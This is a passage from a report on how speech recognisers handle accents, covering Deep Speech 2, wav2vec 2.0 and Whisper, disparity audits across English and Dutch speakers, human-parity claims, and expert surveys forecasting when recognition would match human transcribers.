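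Without a pronunciation dictionary, engineers no longer had to decide whether "pen" should also have the vowel of "bid". If the training data included people who said it that way, the network could learn that this pronunciation is sometimes spelled "pen". It also read the whole utterance in both directions, so in principle it could use the speaker's other words as clues to the accent. The system still used a separate language model when choosing the final text, so it was not purely end-to-end.

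Amodei and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects accuracy by training the same network on random samples of their collection. With 120 hours of speech, the word error rate on mostly read speech was 29.2%. It fell to 13.8% with 1,200 hours and to 8.5% with 12,000. They estimated that every tenfold increase in data removed about 40% of the errors. At that rate, halving the errors takes about 23 times as much speech. That is expensive, but the results showed no sign of the improvement stopping.

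The researchers suspected that the variety of recordings mattered as much as the quantity, and that adding new speakers, rooms and microphones would help more than adding hours at random. They couldn't check this because their recordings lacked the necessary labels.

They also tested accents with 1,024 clips of clean, read speech from each of four groups of speakers. The "Commonwealth" group covers British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand speakers, and the "European" group covers people from European countries where English is not a first language. For comparison, they paid crowd workers to transcribe the same clips.

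| Speakers | Deep Speech 1 | Deep Speech 2 | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Canadian | 15.01% | 7.55% | 4.85% |
| Commonwealth | 28.46% | 13.56% | 8.15% |
| European | 31.20% | 17.55% | 12.76% |
| Indian | 45.35% | 22.44% | 22.15% |

The new system made roughly half as many errors as its predecessor for every group. Amodei and colleagues credit more accented training data and a network able to learn from it, but they changed both at once, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The relative gap between groups barely changed, with both systems making about three times as many errors on Indian speakers as on Americans and Canadians. The gain therefore looks more like a general improvement than a specific solution to accents.

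Deep Speech 2 nearly matched people on Indian speech, but listeners from India would have been a harder standard than the crowd workers it was compared with. Most of those workers lived in the United States and may have had little experience of Indian English. As a group, they got more than a fifth of the words wrong, even though the researchers kept the better of two transcripts for each clip.

### Learning from speech without transcripts

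Transcribing thousands of hours of speech is expensive, and it is hardest to fund for accents that few companies serve. Recordings without transcripts are much easier to find. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, showed how a network could learn from these recordings before training on transcribed speech.

Their method hides about half of the time steps in a recording. For each hidden step, the network must pick the correct speech unit from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones from elsewhere in the same recording. The network develops its own inventory of units during training instead of using a linguist's list of speech sounds. To do well, it has to learn which sounds tend to occur together. The researchers then train it on transcribed speech to produce letters.

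Their experiments on recorded audiobooks distinguish the effects quite well. All three versions below used the same 960 hours of transcribed speech and a separate language model. The figures are for the harder of two test sets.

- Without pretraining, the word error rate was 4.6%.
- Pretraining on the same 960 hours, with the transcripts removed, lowered it to 4.1%.
- Pretraining on 53,200 hours of audiobooks lowered it to 3.3%.

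So the exercise itself helped, and more audio helped further. Pretraining also greatly reduced the need for transcripts. The version pretrained on 53,200 hours had an error rate of 8.2% on the same test after training on only 48 transcribed clips, ten minutes of speech in total.

This is close to what Baker and colleagues asked for in 2009, a system that could learn a new kind of speech from a few examples. But the pretraining audio, the transcribed clips and the test all consisted of people reading books aloud. The result doesn't show that ten minutes of transcribed speech would help much in recognising a neglected accent, though it makes this plausible.

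### Half a million hours of web captions, and more

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI describe a speech recogniser called Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). They trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already came with transcripts, accepting that many of the transcripts would be flawed. Of those hours, 117,000 were in languages other than English and 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations.

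Radford and colleagues used a standard network design for Whisper, so that any improvement would come from the data. Many captions on the web are the output of other recognisers, and these are often all in capitals or have no commas. The team removed the ones they could detect, to keep Whisper from learning to imitate them.

In their controlled test, they trained medium-sized models on different fractions of the data and averaged the results over 12 English test sets:

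| Hours of training data, all languages | English word error rate |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The first fourfold increase in data halved the errors, while the last step, more than a twelvefold increase, cut the error rate by only one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models may have been approaching human accuracy, that they may have needed to be larger or train for longer, or that adding data may have almost stopped helping. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

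A second comparison is less controlled but more informative about unfamiliar speakers. Radford and colleagues compared a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on the LibriSpeech audiobooks with a Whisper model that had the same 2.7% error rate on LibriSpeech's easier test. On CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 35.6% and Whisper 16.2%. Across all the test sets other than LibriSpeech, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. The models' equal scores on audiobooks did not reveal this gap. The two systems differ in design as well as training data, so data can't explain all of it.

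Recognisers could beat professional transcribers on a benchmark and still do worse than people elsewhere, partly because they had often trained on hundreds of hours of recordings very similar to those in the test. A person transcribing audiobooks for a test has usually had no special practice on those recordings. Radford and colleagues argue that the test therefore measures how well the person copes with new material and how well the machine copes with familiar material. They tested Whisper without training it on any of the test collections, which makes the comparison fairer. On 25 varied recordings, its error rate was within a fraction of a percentage point of the rate for professional transcribers working without software.

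*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, attributes Whisper's robustness to accents, noise and speaking styles to the size and diversity of its training data. That is probably right in general, but the controlled test varied only the amount of data, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on more accents.

In 2025 and 2026 developers also built recognisers around large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In the usual design, an audio network turns speech into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the form in which the language model normally receives words. The language model then writes the transcript. Before they receive any speech, these language models have already learned from far more text than Whisper, which learned English only from transcripts.

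A strong language model gives the recogniser much more context for interpreting a speaker whose "pen" sounds like "pin", perhaps including a remark from several minutes earlier. But it can also replace an unclear word with a wrong one that fits the sentence, which a reader won't notice. If the system's score improves, its developers can't tell whether the language model or the audio training was responsible unless they change one and hold the other fixed.

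### Two assumptions that failed

The argument from unbounded variation rested on the assumption that a recogniser needs separate data for each kind of speech. Baker and colleagues were right that nobody could collect all that data, but engineers turned out not to need it. A single network trained on pooled recordings of different accents can learn what two accents have in common from recordings of either one.

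The best evidence for this sharing comes from languages, which differ far more than accents do. Radford and colleagues found that training on many languages and tasks together made small models worse at English but did no harm to sufficiently large ones, and even helped them. The languages that did worse than their amount of data would predict included Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, which are only distantly related to most of the training data. This fits the idea that related languages help each other, although the researchers note that poor data or an unsuitable way of splitting up text could also explain it. Accents of one language have nearly all their words and most of their sounds in common, so a model should be able to reuse even more of what it learns from one accent on another. Radford and colleagues didn't train separate networks for separate accents to test this.

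Sharing has limits. The amount of training speech in each language explained most of the variation in Whisper's error rates across languages, with the error rate halving for every sixteenfold increase. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that deep networks in general get worse gradually as their inputs move away from the training data. For speech the decline can still be steep, as it was when wav2vec 2.0 went from audiobooks to interviews. The sceptics' argument therefore still serves as a warning about speakers who rarely appear in the training data.

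In the 2011 experiment, Seide, Li and Yu removed a third of the errors while keeping the training speech, dictionary, language model and even the hidden Markov model the same. The limit lay in the bell-shaped curves that scored each frame, a narrower part of the system than Fortner or his critics had been arguing about. This is strong evidence against the argument from stalled progress, which assumed that progress on the whole problem had stalled because the scores had stopped improving.

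It is less clear whether this refutes Levinson's claim that incremental improvements to the technology of 1995 would not be enough. A new acoustic model in an otherwise familiar recogniser looks incremental, but the end-to-end models that followed discarded most of the old design, which looks more like the revolution he wanted. Those models still turned sound into words without first working out the meaning, so his prediction about what the replacement would look like has held up poorly.

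In 2015, soon after breaking through one apparent ceiling, Amodei and colleagues suspected there was "little room for a generic speech system to further improve on clean read speech" without adapting it to the task. Their error rate on the easier LibriSpeech test was 5.3%. Radford and colleagues point out that the best result later fell to 1.4%. The systems behind that record had trained on LibriSpeech itself, so they arguably fall outside the forecast. Whisper had not, and its best model reached 2.5%. Whisper's scoring ignores some differences in formatting, which lowers its measured error rate a little, but probably not enough to make the forecast correct.

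### Did machines bypass understanding or learn it?

Pierce argued that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of language. This is the hardest of the three arguments to settle, because machines now transcribe much of what people say, and that can be interpreted in two ways.

On one reading, engineers found a way round Pierce's condition. Huang and colleagues recall that in the early 1970s people expected to need major breakthroughs in artificial intelligence before a recogniser could use higher-level knowledge, such as meaning. The big improvement of 2011 came without them. The system's language model used only the two preceding words and didn't change, so the whole gain came from better scoring of the sound. Whisper's smallest version has 39 million parameters, tiny by current standards, yet on unfamiliar recordings it roughly matched the best models trained on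 LibriSpeech. It would be odd to credit it with a native speaker's intelligence. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* reported in 2021 that language understanding, no longer speech recognition, was holding back voice assistants. If transcription could get that far ahead of understanding, it presumably didn't require much understanding.

On the other reading, the machines did acquire the knowledge Pierce had asked for, but they learned it from examples instead of being programmed with it. Radford and colleagues describe the part of Whisper that writes the text as a language model conditioned on audio. They trained it to use the preceding transcript, hoping it would learn to resolve unclear sounds from context, as Pierce's native speaker does on the noisy train. Recognisers built on large language models take this approach much further. If this reading is right, the machines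 met Pierce's condition, so their success doesn't refute his claim.

One of Whisper's early faults partly supports each side. During development, the system tended to add speakers' names to its transcripts because web transcripts often include them. The names were plausible but almost always wrong. Whisper had clearly learned what transcripts usually contain, which goes beyond matching sounds to words. But a human transcriber who didn't know who was talking would normally leave the name out. Whisper had learned something about language without acquiring the judgement that Pierce probably meant by intelligence.

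The first reading fits the telephone benchmarks better, because the early gains on them came without a better language model. It is less convincing for the machine Pierce had in mind, one that could type any conversation between any speakers. Recent systems for that task increasingly rely on models that have learned a great deal about language, and it is unclear how well they would do without them. A direct test would keep the audio part of a recogniser fixed and pair it with progressively better language models. If the second reading is right, errors on strongly accented speech should fall sharply in long conversations, where there is plenty of context, and hardly at all on isolated words.

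## How well current systems transcribe different accents

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. All five made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

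The Black speakers lived in a rural town in North Carolina, in Washington, DC, and in Rochester, New York. They spoke the dialect African American Vernacular English to varying degrees. The white speakers lived in two parts of California. Koenecke and colleagues took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip, for 19.8 hours of speech in total.

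The average word error rate of the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. The error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

The two sets of interviews came from separate research projects, so differences in recording methods may explain part of the gap. But dialect evidently mattered too. The researchers counted dialect features in a sample of clips from each place and found the fewest in Rochester and the most in North Carolina. The median error rate rose in the same order, from 20% in Rochester to 31% in Washington and 38% in North Carolina. Rochester's rate was close to the 15% and 18% for the two Californian sites.

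Koenecke and colleagues also looked for the part of the recogniser responsible for the gap between Black and white speakers. The systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words each group used. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers tested public ones such as GPT-2. These predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better overall than the white speakers', even though they scored some dialect grammar ("he a pastor") as much less likely than the standard form. When the researchers compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, the gap was just as large, which points to the acoustic model.

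The audit treated expert transcripts as correct, so it has no human error rate to compare with these figures. It does show that experts, at least, could make out the words when they worked carefully.

Two years later, Whisper's error rate on the same collection was 16.2%, less than half the 2020 average for Black speakers. The two teams used different clips and scoring rules, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is so large that those differences probably don't explain all of it.

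### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a company tests a recogniser on 100 people who each say the same number of words. Ninety of them have a common accent and an error rate of 5%. The other ten have a rarer accent and an error rate of 25%. The average is

(90 × 5% + 10 × 25%) / 100 = 7%

An error rate of 7% sounds good, but it describes nobody in the test. The company then releases a new version:

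| | 90 speakers | 10 speakers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% | 25% | 7% |
| New version | 4% | 27% | 6.3% |

The recogniser has improved on average but become worse for the people it already served badly. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) warns that averages and some combined measures of bias can mislead in this way when groups differ in size.

Real test sets can be far more lopsided. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, has 29 hours of English in 15 European accents among 1,800 hours of transcribed speech. A developer who reports one score for the whole collection would hardly notice if the recogniser failed on all 29 hours.

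Even with separate figures for each group, the gap can be expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. In the old version above, the smaller group's error rate is 20 percentage points higher, or five times as high. If the company halved both groups' error rates, the gap would shrink to 10 points, but the ratio would stay the same. Most of the recent studies report the gap in points, so a shrinking gap may just mean that the recogniser has improved for everyone.

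### English accents in 2025 and 2026

Results from recent tests of accented English vary widely, partly because the speakers differ so much. *PAREDA* (2026) is a collection of conversations about language-technology research, mostly between speakers of Australian and Indian English. Phi-4, one of the three recognisers tested, had an error rate of 8.62% for the Australians and 8.96% for the Indians. The lowest rate for any system and accent in the test was 4.08%, on Indian speech. The earlier Deep Speech 2 had shown a threefold gap for Indian speakers. People who discuss research in English are probably more fluent than most second-language speakers, so this is a favourable case, but it shows that a large gap isn't inevitable.

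*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested recognisers for banking assistants on British speakers and averaged the results over six kinds of acoustic conditions. One version of Nemotron had the same error rate, 17.4%, for Scottish and southern English speakers. Cohere's model had an average error rate of 15.3%, with only 1.6 points between its best and worst accent groups. But a version of Qwen3-ASR that processes audio in chunks got 22.2% of words wrong for Scottish speakers, 9.4 points more than for its best group. Companies had trouble decades ago when they took a British recogniser to Scotland. A Scottish customer may now have no trouble, depending on which model the bank uses.

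To look for a trend, Metzger and colleagues ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including Whisper and Google's Chirp 3, on eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used as benchmarks. In each set, they measured the gap in error rates between a standard accent, American or southern British, and the accent with the highest average error rate. Averaged over the 16 systems, the smallest gap was 9 points, between Irish and southern British speakers. The largest was 26 points, between Americans and Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*.

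The gap shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight sets. On one, the set with Irish speakers, it widened again with each of the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back to the average for the whole period. On the other set, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

Metzger and colleagues conclude that accent gaps do not reliably close as models get larger. Their evidence supports that, but it does not show that nothing has improved. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline in the gaps. The systems also come from different laboratories with different aims. Meta's MMS, for example, was meant to cover more than a thousand languages, and nobody looking for the most accurate English recogniser would have switched to it from Whisper.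 A trend across all 16 systems is therefore a poor guide to how the best available system changed from year to year.

The same study is more persuasive about why progress is so uneven. The developers' own reports contain 61 benchmark tests of English, only 12 of which use a benchmark designed with different accents in mind. A developer who makes a recogniser worse for Americans will notice before release, but can easily miss the same fault for other speakers. On one set of short sentences, MMS did 65 points worse than the preceding Whisper model for speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language. In all eight sets, the average setback from one system to a later one was larger for the worst-served accent than for the standard one, though in two of them the difference could be due to chance.

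Researchers have tested African accents less than their number of speakers would justify. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) introduced tests covering several countries and fields of work because earlier evaluations had left out modern recognisers or covered too few uses. A 2025 study by Weilinghoff found some evidence of an accuracy gap between African and British accents, with most versions of Whisper making fewer errors on Scottish than on Nigerian English.

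Developers may also have trained a recogniser on the recordings in a public test, which would inflate its score. Two recent benchmarks use new recordings to reduce this risk. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) has 129 hours of role-played customer service calls in 14 English accents. Among the open-weight models it tested, which anyone can download, even those with good average scores had a large gap between their best and worst accents. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) has ten hours each of Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Filipino, Scottish and Singaporean English, and also reports substantial gaps between standard and accented speech.

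Some apparent accent gaps also reflect other differences between test sets. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) recorded 57 speakers and found that every open model it tried did much worse on them than on the LibriSpeech audiobooks. But the LibriSpeech scores came from the developers' own published figures, and the two sets differ in much more than accent. The paper warns against attributing the difference to accent alone.

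### Dutch speakers, young and old

Jasmin, a collection of Dutch recordings, is rare in that researchers have used it for repeated audits of speech recognition. It has about 65 hours of speech from children, teenagers and older adults from several regions of the Netherlands and Flanders, along with people learning Dutch. The speakers read aloud and also talk to a machine.

Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI on Dutch speech. The largest gap in error rate between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 percentage points, compared with 16.1 for age and 11.7 for gender. The researchers compared non-native adults, who were between beginner and lower intermediate level, with native teenagers, who had the lowest error rates of the Dutch groups.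 Learners also hesitate and build sentences differently from native speakers, so accent was only one of the difficulties for the systems.

Regional accents caused much less trouble. Differences between regions were small for Dutch children and teenagers, but for older adults they were significant in every system on read speech, with the highest error rates in the south. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), an earlier audit of the same collection, found the same pattern. Its recogniser got 35.7% of words wrong for older southerners reading aloud and 17.0% for older northerners, while teenagers' error rates differed by only about six points across regions. The paper suggests that older people have stronger regional accents. If so, systems may be handling regional accents better partly because younger people grow up sounding more alike.

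Zhang and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Dutch system twice, in June 2024 and July 2025. The later version did worse in 19 of 20 comparisons, yet the gap between non-native adults and native teenagers narrowed on three of the four types of recording. Because a gap can narrow while a system gets worse for nearly everybody, it is useful to ask for the error rates as well as the gap.

One of their experiments bears on whether recognisers use context, as Pierce thought a listener must. The team first gave each system short clips of single utterances, then joined the clips from each recording in order. Joining them lowered the error rate by an average of 12.2 percentage points for Whisper's second large version and 4.1 for the third. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the part of Whisper that predicts text, which received more of the conversation. The averages cover all speakers, so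 they don't show that context helps most when the accent is strong. With one combination of settings, the third version also produced so much text that nobody had spoken in the longer recordings that its error rate on Dutch passed 100%.

Further training can narrow the gap for learners. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch, 2025) reports that training Whisper on speech from the Jasmin collection cut its errors on non-native adults by 67%. The test speech came from the same collection, so the gain would probably be smaller for learners recorded elsewhere. Still, a modest amount of relevant speech made a large difference, as it did with older methods.

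Results for Chinese depend on whether a benchmark treats a variety as an accent or a separate language. *Back to Basics* (2026) tests regional varieties of Mandarin but leaves out Cantonese, because Mandarin and Cantonese speakers can't understand each other. *GigaSpeechBench* includes Cantonese and five other varieties as dialects. For one of these, Min, it supplies Mandarin translations instead of transcripts because the link between written characters and pronunciation is so complicated. A poor score on Min would be weak evidence about how well a system handles the kinds of accents discussed elsewhere in this report.

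### What Microsoft meant by human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached human parity on conversational speech. Parity here meant doing as well as professional transcribers on two sets of American telephone calls. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on calls between strangers about an assigned topic and 11.3% on more open-ended calls between friends and relatives, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Claims Speech Recognition ‘Parity’* (2016). The error rates for Microsoft's system were 5.9% and 11.1% respectively. MIT Technology Review (2016) wrote that Microsoft might have "moved the goalposts" but that machines were clearly overtaking people.

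Whether a system had reached human parity depended on how carefully the human transcribers had worked. In 2017 IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5% on the calls between strangers, but IBM did not claim parity. It had measured human performance again with Appen, a speech technology company, as Speech Technology Magazine's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* reported, and found an error rate of 5.1%. By that standard neither company had reached parity. The two human baselines differed by 0.8 points, more than the gap either company reported between its system and human transcribers.

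The recordings were also fairly easy to transcribe. Microsoft's project page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, calls parity a moving target and says the calls between strangers had little background noise. It lists meetings, noisy places and distant microphones as harder cases still to come. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, an essay about the claims, found that the gap between people and machines changed dramatically with the noise level.

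In a test of how well a system handles accents, the choice of speakers matters most. A test on American telephone calls can't establish parity for an Indian or Nigerian speaker, however carefully the transcribers work. In *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?*, Beaver (2022) wrote from the perspective of people who use the technology that parity did not seem to hold in real applications, especially for non-native speakers. He welcomed a move from single scores to collections of varied and difficult tasks, but hoped that true parity in commercial products was close.

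A better comparison would give people and machines the same accented recordings. Van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken did a version of this as early as 1995, in *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance*. They played 80 newspaper sentences, read by native British and American speakers, to 30 listeners and three recognisers. The native listeners got 2.6% of the words wrong and the machines 12.6%.

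The closest recent equivalent is a Dutch study, *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026), which compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on speech from children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The systems did about as well as the listeners and sometimes better, and Google's telephone recogniser did best. That is a big change from 1995, but the researchers call their results preliminary and say that the choice of test recordings affected the outcome. In the Flemish part, described in Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, each participant transcribed 40 separate samples. Listeners who hear isolated samples lack the context of a conversation, which Pierce thought gave people much of their advantage. The comparison also left out non-native speakers, for whom the Dutch systems had done worst.

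### Three standards for success

Whether the old doubts turned out to be wrong depends on which standard a recogniser has to meet.

Current systems produce usable transcripts for many regional accents and many fluent second-language speakers, provided the recording is reasonably clear, so any claim that machines could never usefully transcribe varied speakers has failed. But whether a transcript is usable depends on the job. Samuel wanted correcting a transcript to take no more effort than typing it. *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?*, a 2020 Scientific American article by a radio producer, reported that cleaning up a transcript with 94% of the words right could take almost as long as transcribing by hand. A transcript with the same number of errors may be good enough for finding a passage in a long recording.

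Speech recognisers can still perform poorly in harder conditions. *Decoding disparities*, an audit from 2024, tested them on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients during home visits in the United States. The best, an Amazon system, had an average error rate of 59%, partly because it assigned correctly transcribed words to the wrong person. Safety-critical work requires even greater reliability. Lohn notes that even aviation's standard for low-risk systems allows only about one failure in a thousand hours. A recogniser with a 5% error rate makes seven or eight mistakes a minute when people speak at 150 words a minute.

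The evidence that current systems match a typical listener is encouraging but thin. It suggests that they match professional transcribers on some clear American speech, and perhaps ordinary listeners on short samples of native Dutch and Flemish. There seems to be no good recent comparison for African and second-language English, so nobody can say with confidence whether current systems have reached this standard. Deep Speech 2's near tie with mostly US-based transcribers on Indian English doesn't settle the matter. A proper test would use whole conversations with realistic noise and state how much experience the listeners had with each accent. This gap matters for scoring forecasts because surveys of AI researchers have used a typical human as the standard in their milestone on accented speech.

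Current systems don't transcribe all accents with equal accuracy. Some models come close for particular pairs of accents, such as Australian and Indian English in *PAREDA*, but every broad test with published gaps found large ones for some speakers. People don't transcribe all accents equally well either. In the Deep Speech 2 comparison, the human transcribers had a wider gap between North American and Indian speakers than the machine did. That doesn't excuse a company's recogniser, though, because a customer with an unfamiliar accent can ask a person to listen again, or find one who knows the accent, while every caller gets the same recogniser.

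## What researchers forecast, and how the forecasts scored

Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield wanted to find out how many specialists shared the doubts about speech recognition that a few sceptics had expressed in letters and essays. Every six years from 1997 to 2021, he polled people attending ASRU, a leading workshop in the field. He asked them when each event on a list of possible events would happen and let them answer "never", so the polls separate people who expected a long wait from people who saw a permanent limit.

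### Five polls of speech researchers

The 1997 workshop took place the same year the first dictation programs for continuous speech went on sale. Moore gave attendees twelve statements and asked for the year each would become true. One was that speech recognition would be as accurate as the average human transcriber. Moore (2005) reports in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* that at least one person thought this had already happened, while another expected it in the year 3001.

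The answers were more pessimistic than the organisers had expected, and the field already knew from Pierce's letter that published pessimism could hurt research budgets. After discussing how funding agencies might react, the people at the meeting agreed not to publish the results, which came out only in 2005, alongside those of the second poll. Anyone who studied published opinion in the late 1990s would therefore have missed these doubts.

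*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) brings together the five polls. The last column below is an average calculated from the paper's figures.

| Poll | Respondents | Median year for matching the average transcriber | "Never" on that statement | "Never" on all 12 statements | "Never" without two half-joking statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% | 17% | 8% |
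| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% | 22% | 13% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% | 28% | 17% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% | 17% | 8% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |

The two half-joking statements were that nobody would need speech research any more, and that people hoarse from talking to computers would buy keyboards instead. Until 2015 most respondents answered "never" to both, but those answers are weak evidence of what they thought machines could do. Leaving these statements out roughly halves the "never" share in the first four polls.

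Belief in a permanent limit was always a minority view. Even in the 2009 poll, the most pessimistic of the five, about four in five respondents gave a date by which speech recognition would match the average transcriber. Seide, Li and Yu published their deep-network breakthrough two years later. Fortner's obituary for speech recognition, published in May 2010, exaggerated a pessimism that many specialists shared. Experience did not protect against it, since the 2009 poll found no link between how long respondents had worked on speech and how optimistic they were.

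By 2015 the mood had changed. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016), an earlier paper on the first four polls, suggests two reasons: the launch of Apple's Siri in 2011 and the spread of deep learning. Some respondents also mentioned that companies were already claiming human-level performance on particular tasks.

In these polls, "never" was sometimes a forecast about customers rather than about what machines can do. In 2015, 41% of respondents said that booking flights by voice over the telephone would never become the norm, up from 5% in 1997. They explained that websites were easier to use, so their answer isn't evidence that experts thought the task too hard for a computer.

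### Too sure of the method, too hopeful about the dates

The most instructive "never" answers were about the researchers' own tools. In 2003 Moore added a statement that most recognisers would have completely abandoned hidden Markov models, and 41% of respondents said this would never happen. The median date was 2040. By 2015 the "never" share had fallen to 9% and the median date to 2025, and in 2021 nobody answered "never". Wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper both turn sound into text without a hidden Markov model. The move away from these models was clear long before 2040, but it is harder to establish whether most systems in use have completely abandoned them, since that would require a count of them all.

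These respondents knew hidden Markov models better than almost anyone, and many had spent their careers improving them. From that experience they knew how well the method worked and how hard it would be to beat, but they knew much less about what somebody might invent in the next ten years.

The same people were also too optimistic about many dates. The 2021 respondents' answers show which of the 1997 forecasts had slipped.

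| Event | Median year given in 1997 | Median year given in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs come with dictation | 2000 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2022 |
| Voice control in cars is as common as power windows | 2007 | 2030 |
| Booking flights by voice over the telephone is the norm | 2007 | 2030 |
| Television captions are automatic everywhere | 2010 | 2025 |
| Courts and parliaments use automatic transcripts | 2020 | 2030 |
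| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without realising | 2050 | 2030 |

The 2021 column also records opinions, so it can't prove when anything happened. But respondents who gave 2030 as the date for an event evidently didn't think it had happened by 2021. On that basis, the 1997 respondents' date of 2007 for flights was at least 14 years too early.

The last row, on a machine that could pass for a person on the telephone, is the only one of the ten serious statements for which the 2021 date is earlier than the 1997 date. In 1997 it seemed the hardest of the serious items, and 30% of respondents said such a machine would never exist. This fits Levinson's remark that technical forecasters are too pessimistic about the distant future, though one row is weak evidence for a general rule.

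The researchers did better than at least one famous optimist, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books supplied several of the statements added in 2003. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would create most text using continuous speech recognition. The 2003 respondents put this in 2100, and nearly half said never. They were right to doubt that it would happen soon, since the median answer in 2021 was still 2050.

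In the 1997 poll, the median forecast for when recognisers would match the average transcriber was 2020. By about then, they matched professionals on some clear American telephone calls. If that counts, the first poll did well, and the later polls, with medians of 2030 and 2035, did worse. The 1997 forecast was probably too early if the average transcriber also has to deal with unfamiliar accents and noise. Both readings are fair because Moore's statement doesn't specify the recordings.

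All these dates are hard to trust because the answers moved an average of six years into the future between 1997 and 2003, exactly as much time as had passed. Moore saw "strong evidence" that people put most hard challenges a fixed number of years away. Respondents also favoured round years such as 2050. One respondent in 1997 answered "in 10 years" to every statement, adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

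The 2021 poll appeared to break the pattern, as several of the predicted dates were only about a year away. But only 21 people replied, and Moore and Marxer warn that small numbers limit what we can conclude from some of the figures. If 10% of the field still believed machines would never match the average transcriber, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about one time in nine. The respondents weren't a random sample, and they may have been unusually confident, since about 62% were willing to put their names to their answers, compared with 11% in 2015.

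### A forecast that names accents

None of Moore's statements mentions accents, but a different series of surveys, answered by AI researchers in general, does. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs a research project called AI Impacts, and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) lists 32 milestones from the survey, including matching a typical human at transcribing speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment".

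Each respondent saw only a few milestones, and 33 people answered this one. They estimated when the task would be feasible, whether or not any laboratory attempted it. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Grace and her colleagues asked the question in two ways. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the years by which the chance of success will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance of success by certain future years. People who answer in the fixed-years framing consistently give later forecasts, although the two framings should produce matching answers.

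The published forecast for the accent milestone was a 50% chance within 7.8 years, or by early 2024. People who later scored the survey used ten years, or 2026, which was the median answer among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities form. To get 7.8, Grace and colleagues combined both forms, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average reached 50%.

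An invented example shows how these methods can come apart. Suppose three people expect even odds after 3, 10 and 15 years. The middle answer is 10. Suppose also that they put the chance of success within eight years at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average of those is

(90% + 40% + 20%) / 3 = 50%

so the averaged forecast is eight years, because the person who expects success soon is nearly certain of it by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. For this milestone the choice makes a difference of about two years, which is enough to decide whether a forecaster looks early or late.

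Grace's team repeated the question with the same wording in 2022, and the median answer moved from 2026 to 2027. The date had moved by one year in the six years between surveys, so respondents weren't simply pushing it back as the speech researchers had done between 1997 and 2003.

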